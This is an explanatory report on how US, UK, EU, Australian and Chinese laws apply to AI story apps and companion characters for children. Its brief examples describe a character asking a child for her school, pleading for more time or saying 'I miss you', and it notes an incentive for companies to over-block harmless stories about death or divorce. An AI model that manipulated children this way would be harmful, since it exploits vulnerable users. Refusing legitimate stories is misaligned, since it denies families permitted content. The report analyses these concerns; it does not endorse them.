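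Parents still have some protection under a different law, which lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices regardless of who supplied the data. If a company promised to delete family photos after 30 days and then kept them, that could be a deceptive practice. But this protection depends on what the company promised, whereas COPPA would require a deletion timetable.

Developers can also design their apps to protect photos. AutiHero, a research tool that helps parents make illustrated stories for autistic children, converts family photographs into stylised portraits. A child can recognise herself and her family in the story without seeing a realistic picture of her face on every page. If the book leaked, the portraits would probably reveal less than photographs.

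The privacy this provides depends on what happens to the original photo. An app that makes the portrait on a server still receives the photo, so it should delete the photo as soon as the portrait is ready. Making the portrait on the family's device would be better. Some commenters told the FTC that COPPA wouldn't cover a photo processed this way, because nobody collects it online. A portrait that looks a lot like Mia could still identify her, especially beside her name.

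### Collecting data to check a user's age

A service may want to scan a user's face to find out whether she is under 13, but if she is, COPPA requires a parent's consent before the service takes the picture. The FTC declined to make an exception for such scans in its 2025 changes to the rule.

It relaxed its position on 25 February 2026. In the FTC's *COPPA* policy statement, the agency says it won't enforce the rule against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. The operator has to:

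- use the information for nothing else, and delete it promptly
- share it only with companies that give written assurances about its security, use and deletion
- explain the collection clearly in its privacy policy
- keep the information reasonably secure
- take reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate

It must also follow the rest of the COPPA rule. The statement gives no figure for reasonable accuracy, so it is unclear whether the FTC would accept face scans like those in the Australian trial, which let most twelve-year-olds through.

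The policy doesn't apply to services aimed mainly at children, so a bedtime story app for six-year-olds can't take selfies of its users without consent to check their ages. It has little reason to check, since it has to treat them all as children anyway.

Commissioners approved the statement by 2 votes to 0, according to the FTC. It is a promise about enforcement and doesn't change the rule, which the agency also plans to review. The law firm Davis Polk reports that an adviser to the FTC's chair called the statement a "very narrow carveout".

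### Enforcement so far

The maximum penalty for violating COPPA is $53,088 per violation, according to *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* (Dupree and Bates, 2026). If each affected child counted as one violation, a company that broke the rule for 1,000 children could face a penalty of up to about $53 million.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and had not properly honoured parents' requests to delete their data. The case predates the current rule but is one of the most relevant for talking characters.

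Davis Polk describes three settlements from 2025. The game developer Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million over allegations that included collecting children's data without parental consent. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube. The FTC alleged that Apitor, which makes robot toys, let third-party software in its app collect children's personal information without notifying parents or getting their consent. A story app's developer could make the same mistake by adding an outside speech or image service without checking what it collects.

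The largest recent case involves the social media company TikTok. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with the company over children's privacy, with $300 million due immediately and the rest once a court entered an order. The following month a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

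None of these cases concerned a model that writes stories for children, and the FTC may not have brought such a case yet. In May 2025 a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, two American advocacy groups, asked the FTC to investigate Google's plan to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13. The coalition questioned whether Google was getting verifiable parental consent or only telling parents that they could switch Gemini off. When COPPA requires consent, telling parents isn't enough, and the operator must get a parent's permission before it collects the child's data. The complaint doesn't show that Google broke the law, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

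Campaigners got quicker results from a retailer. On 23 November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By 3 December, Amazon had removed a number of them, including toys from Curio, the maker of Gabbo, according to Fairplay's account in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon said brands selling AI toys need its advance approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys, and asked it to make the approval process public.

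### The story itself

Amazon's conditions cover safety as well as privacy, but COPPA doesn't regulate what a story contains. An operator that gets the father's consent, keeps Mia's requests out of AI training and deletes her recordings on time would not break the rule by giving her a story in which a bear hides in an old refrigerator. COPPA doesn't require an operator to filter its stories, test them or employ anyone who knows about young children. In its notice to Mia's father, the operator has to explain what the app will collect from her, but not whether anyone has checked its stories.

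## What do design codes and AI laws add?

COPPA is mainly about parental permission. Once Mia's father has agreed, a story app can collect her photograph and voice. A design duty requires the company to work out how its service could harm children and to reduce those risks, even if every parent has agreed.

Suppose the father ticks a box that lets the app show Mia's books, with her name and face, in a public gallery. His agreement may be enough under a consent rule, but under a design duty the company still has to justify offering a public gallery to six-year-olds. The two approaches overlap a little, since COPPA's security and deletion rules also apply whatever a parent agrees to.

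The argument for design duties is that parents are poorly placed to judge services themselves. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, points out in *Age appropriate design* (2022) that parents and children struggle to make informed choices about how services use data. Often their only real choice is to avoid the service, which means the child also loses its benefits.

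### The UK Children's Code

Companies have had to conform to the UK's age-appropriate design code, usually called the Children's Code, since September 2021. It protects everyone under 18, whereas COPPA covers only children under 13.

The code applies to online services that are "likely to be accessed by children", including those that adults also use. "Likely" means more probable than not. A company has to consider how much its service appeals to children and what it does to keep them out. If children already form a "substantive and identifiable" group of its users, the code applies. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, deliberately set no percentage. Its guidance *Likely to be accessed by children* explains that the code doesn't extend to every service a child could theoretically reach.

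An open-prompt story app for children clearly meets this test, and a general assistant with millions of teenage users should too. A tool like StoryKit, in which an adult types and a child listens, is harder to classify because the child may never use the service. But UK data protection law protects the person the data is about, whoever supplies it. Mia's photograph is still her personal data when her father uploads it, so she keeps the law's basic protections even where the code doesn't apply. COPPA probably doesn't protect her when he supplies the photograph.

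The code has 15 standards, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Standards |
|---|---|
| Weighing the risks | Best interests of the child; a written assessment of data risks; protection suited to the child's age; no harmful use of data; keeping to the company's own published rules |
| Handling data | High-privacy default settings; collecting the minimum; limits on sharing, location tracking and profiling |
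| Dealing with the child | Clear explanations; a sign when a parent is monitoring; no nudging towards weaker privacy; tools for reporting concerns |
| Hardware | Connected toys and devices must allow for all of the above |

Four of these matter most to a story app, including high-privacy defaults and data minimisation. High-privacy defaults keep a child's stories private from the start unless the company can show a compelling reason for another setting. Data minimisation means collecting only what the app needs for the parts that the child is "actively and knowingly engaged" in, with a separate choice for each part. A six-year-old probably can't be knowingly engaged in training a language model. A child who wants a story without pictures of herself shouldn't have to supply a photograph.

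The rule on nudging forbids only design tricks that lead children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. If Bruno asks Mia which school she goes to when the story doesn't need to know, the app may break the rule. If he begs for five more minutes, it probably doesn't, although the separate standard on harmful uses of data could apply if the app used what it knew about Mia to choose his plea.

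Finally, the company has to make the child's best interests a primary consideration. This is the broadest standard and the hardest to test.

The code lets companies either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or apply its standards to all users.

The code explains how data protection law applies to children. It isn't itself a law, but the regulator and the courts have to take it into account. A company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it obeyed the law, and the maximum fine for serious breaches is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Parliament has since put some of the code's ideas into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which requires services that children are likely to access to consider how best to protect and support them when planning how to handle data. Those changes are now in force, according to *Comply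 with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, an official guidance page updated in August 2026.

All of this concerns data. Like COPPA, the code doesn't regulate the story itself.

### California's version, and the fight over it

California's legislature followed the British example in 2022 and unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect. The case has been twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which issued the latest ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), on 12 March.

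The law lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and the court read any one of them as enough. For example, the service may be directed to children under COPPA's definition, have a significant number of child users, or have "design elements" that interest children, such as games, cartoons and music. An illustrated story app would almost certainly have such design elements.

NetChoice argued that this definition made the whole law a restriction on speech. A company has to examine its own content for things that appeal to children to know whether the law applies, and US courts are very suspicious of laws that treat speech differently based on its content. The state replied that the definition only identifies which businesses have duties, and that it could also cover a ride-hailing or ticketing app with many teenage customers, regardless of what the app publishes.

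NetChoice and the state also disagreed about age estimation. The law requires a business either to estimate the ages of child users or to give all users the privacy protections meant for children. NetChoice said that businesses would have to estimate ages to decide what content suited each user, and that this would restrict speech. The lower court had added that estimating ages would mean collecting private information. The state answered that the requirement concerns privacy settings, not content, and offered evidence of methods that need no extra data.

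The judges sided with the state on both points for now, largely because NetChoice had challenged the law as a whole instead of its effect on particular companies. To win such a challenge, NetChoice had to show the full range of businesses the law affects and that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, and it hadn't assembled the evidence. The court didn't decide that the law is constitutional.

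NetChoice won on vagueness. Several provisions depend on whether a use of data is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or in the "best interests of children". The state offered clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser. The judges called these extreme cases and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. They accepted that family courts apply a "best interests" test every day, but a family judge considers the facts of one child's life, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service.

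A story about a rabbit whose gran dies could comfort one grieving child and keep another awake, so a company couldn't be sure its story app was legal if the app drew on what each child had told it.

Since the ruling took effect on 3 April 2026, the law has been partly in force. This is the position according to Pozza, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *April 3 Update*, a law firm's summary:

| In force | Blocked |
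|---|---|
| Estimate ages, or protect everyone's privacy | Written assessments of risks to children |
| High-privacy default settings | Ban on harmful uses of children's data |
| Notices in language that suits the child's age | Limits on profiling children |
| A signal when someone is monitoring the child | Limits on collecting, sharing or reusing data |
| Limits on collecting precise location | Ban on manipulative design |
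| No reuse of data collected for age checks | |

Pozza and colleagues also list a duty for companies to enforce their own published policies. The state hadn't appealed against the block on that duty, so its status is less certain.

Of the four British standards that matter most to a story app, California can currently enforce only one, the high-privacy defaults. The exception to that rule also depends on the "best interests of children", but it survives because NetChoice didn't challenge it in this case.

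Each side has described the ruling as a victory. On its page about the case, NetChoice says five of the six provisions it contested are still blocked and the sixth is "hanging by a thread". The count is accurate but leaves out the provisions NetChoice never contested, which are now in force. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* that legislators could delete the vague phrases and keep the substance. Johnson (2026), who wrote Common Sense Media's brief in support of the law, reads the ruling similarly in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*.

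Lawyers also disagree about what the ruling means for other states. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that other states' design codes use the same terms and could face new challenges. EPIC replies that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms. Both can be right, because states copied the California text at different times. The law may change again, since NetChoice says it will return to the lower court with fuller evidence. When NetChoice renewed its challenge before, California agreed to delay enforcement temporarily.

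### Which laws reach the story or the character

**The UK's Online Safety Act** regulates content directly by requiring companies to protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from harmful content too. In the parliamentary briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully in force by mid-2027. But Parliament passed it in 2023 with social media and search engines in mind, and many story apps are neither.

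In Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the regulator explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users
- it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them
- it can't generate pornography

A typical talking character meets all three. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet are also generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic.

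Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images that Grok had made there, but it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. The government is consulting from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027 on which services to cover, and the candidates include image, video and audio generators. It plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Companies that broke them could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

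The proposals deal only with illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images or encouragement of suicide. They would matter for an app that alters photographs of children, but they would not cover a legal story that is unsuitable for a six-year-old.

The UK government has separate plans for characters. In *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move* (June 2026), it said that "romantic companion" chatbots would have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for under-18s. The law firm CMS (2026) quotes a later government statement with narrower wording, which refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". That wording might cover Grok's adult companions, but perhaps not Good Rudi, the cartoon panda, which does not seem to have been designed for that purpose.

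The planned ban on social media for under-16s could also affect story apps with social features. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) explains that the government will also restrict contact from strangers on other services, including games, and expects the changes to take effect in spring 2027. A story app that lets children message other users would be an obvious candidate for these restrictions, unlike one that only produces books.

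**The European Union** has two relevant laws. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines for these platforms. They recommend making accounts private by default and limiting features that encourage excessive use. They also advise against turning on built-in AI chatbots automatically for children or pressing children to use them. The law defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' material to the public, so a private bedtime app is outside this duty, as it is outside the British Act. The duty also exempts most small companies.

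The EU AI Act has no such limit. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if the aim or effect is to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidance gives the example of a toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges for digital rewards, which is close to the worries about talking characters. A single story about a bear in a refrigerator would be a much weaker case. It might lead to serious harm, but a regulator would have to argue that the app had exploited the child's age, when more likely nobody had thought about it. The Act also includes a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which was due to apply from August 2026.

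**California's companion chatbot law**, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and deals specifically with AI characters. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators need a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the character is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

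Most of these duties suit a lonely fifteen-year-old better than a young child. A six-year-old who talks to Bruno for twenty minutes before bed would never reach the three-hour reminder, and she may not understand the disclosure. The law also exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sex. If a story app counts as a video game, a developer who kept a character strictly to the story might be exempt from the law altogether. That would be reasonable for safety, except that the developer would then have no duty under the law to make sure the character responded properly if a child said she wanted to hurt herself.

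**Australia**'s online safety codes, which industry bodies draft and a regulator, eSafety, registers and enforces, now cover AI companions. The companion rules took effect in March 2026. They are aimed at chatbots that can produce sexual material or material that promotes self-harm, and require companies to keep children away from that material. By law, Australia's privacy regulator must also register a children's privacy code, closer to the British one, by 10 December 2026.

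In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that went further than any of these. The draft called for a special mode for minors and for a guardian's consent before a child could use an AI for emotional companionship.

### One child, one app, three sets of rules

In a hypothetical example, Tom, a seven-year-old in Leeds, opens a story app, gives his name, uploads a photo of himself, and asks for a story about an otter called Pip. The app writes and illustrates a book in which Tom and Pip sail down a river. Tom posts it in the app's gallery, where other families can read it. Then he chats with Pip, who remembers the voyage and asks about his day.

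The two British regimes apply to Tom directly. California's chatbot law would apply only if the company offered the app there, so the last column shows what the company would have to do for a child like him in San Diego.

| What Tom does | Children's Code | Online Safety Act | California's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives his name and photograph | Collect the minimum; assess the risks | Nothing | Nothing |
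| Gets a private story | Rules on the use of his data, not on the plot | Nothing, if the app doesn't search or share | Nothing |
| Posts it in the gallery | Private unless there is a compelling reason | Protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content | Nothing |
| Chats with Pip | Limits on profiling and on what the app keeps | Nothing, if the app doesn't search or share | Say that Pip is an AI; suggest breaks; have a self-harm procedure |

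The gallery makes the biggest difference because AI-generated material that users share counts as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act, so the company has to assess and reduce the risks. The Act treats material that encourages dangerous stunts as harmful to children. If Tom's story has Pip daring him to jump off a bridge, the company may have a duty to keep it away from children in the gallery, but not when the app first writes it for Tom.

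The gallery may even bring the chat under the Act, because Ofcom says a chatbot is covered if it is part of a service where users share things. It is less clear how far the duties would then extend to a private conversation. A developer could also change its legal position by accident, for example by letting Pip look up facts about otters on several websites, which might make Pip a search service.

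If the gallery were removed, the Act would no longer apply to the company. The change would protect Tom from strangers, but it would not make the story or the conversation any safer.

Some of the most likely failures fall outside all three regimes. No regime requires the company to check that Tom's story suits a seven-year-old, that its pictures match the text, or that Pip is right about spiders. Pip may tell Tom "I miss you", as long as a child in California is also notified that Pip is an AI. The company doesn't have to test the app with simulated children or publish how often its filters fail, and no one has to ask the listener's age when a parent makes the story. The EU AI Act would cover deliberate or serious manipulation, but not ordinary carelessness. General consumer law might help a family after an injury, but it gives developers little guidance beforehand.

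### Do the codes change anything?

The best evidence is about large social media companies. Steve Wood, a former UK deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. Announcements peaked in 2021, the year companies had to conform to the Children's Code. YouTube, for example, turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night.

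The timing strongly suggests that the code mattered, although American politicians and other regulators were also pressing the same companies that year. Wood had helped to oversee the code, and he counted announcements, which don't show whether children became safer. The changes were also the kind that a data code handles well. A company can switch off autoplay once for everyone, but it can't do the same with unsuitable stories.

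The evidence is thinner for generative AI. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and three days later xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. At the time, there was also a public outcry, and other governments were threatening action. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after California's governor signed the companion chatbot law, but it was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families. No one can say how much of either change was due to regulation.

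**Vagueness** is the best-supported objection, since a court has accepted it. It is less damaging in Britain, where the regulator publishes detailed guidance, takes a company's efforts into account and often gives it time to fix problems. California's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A careless mistake affecting 1,000 children could cost $2.5 million, so companies there have more reason to want precise wording. However, a rule that listed the forbidden features would be clear but would miss features invented later.

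Compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, who make many of the story apps. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting them. California's design code applies only to businesses that have revenue above about $25 million or trade in personal data on a large scale. This spares very small companies a lot of paperwork, but children can't tell how big the company behind an app is. The British code has no such threshold and instead calls for proportionate effort from small companies, which seems better for products aimed at young children.

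Companies that operate in several places also face rules that differ between them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states. She expects a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children much. In Britain, Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thinks the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive and that chatbots would need their own rules on top of it. He may be right about the complexity, but the current rules aren't simple either, because adding a gallery or a web search can change which ones apply to an otherwise identical app.

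NetChoice argues that California's law in practice forces websites either to police speech or to verify ages, which would mean collecting sensitive documents from everyone. But the law also lets companies comply by protecting every user's privacy as if they were children. This is easy for a children's story app and feasible for a general assistant, because adults can still read everything they were entitled to read. The objection is much stronger against laws that restrict content or ban minors from a service, such as the British plan for romantic chatbots, because those laws require companies to separate children from adults, which they will sometimes get wrong.

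Similarly, a company that faces a large fine for harmful content and none for refusing a good story will block too much, and stories about death or divorce would probably be among the first it blocked. This concern was part of the free-speech case against California's risk assessments. The appeals court blocked the assessments in 2024 because they required companies to judge and reduce children's exposure to harmful material. Ambrose likewise criticises legislators for copying age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media laws, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

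Some design duties carry little of this risk. Requiring an app to keep a child's books private, delete the child's photographs, and stop characters from asking where the child goes to school would not block good stories. A legislator could also require companies to test their apps with children's requests and publish both the bad stories the apps let through and the good ones they refused. That would put some pressure on companies to reduce both kinds of error without a government deciding what children may read. An American court might still object, since it could see a mandatory report on a company's own stories as compelled speech.
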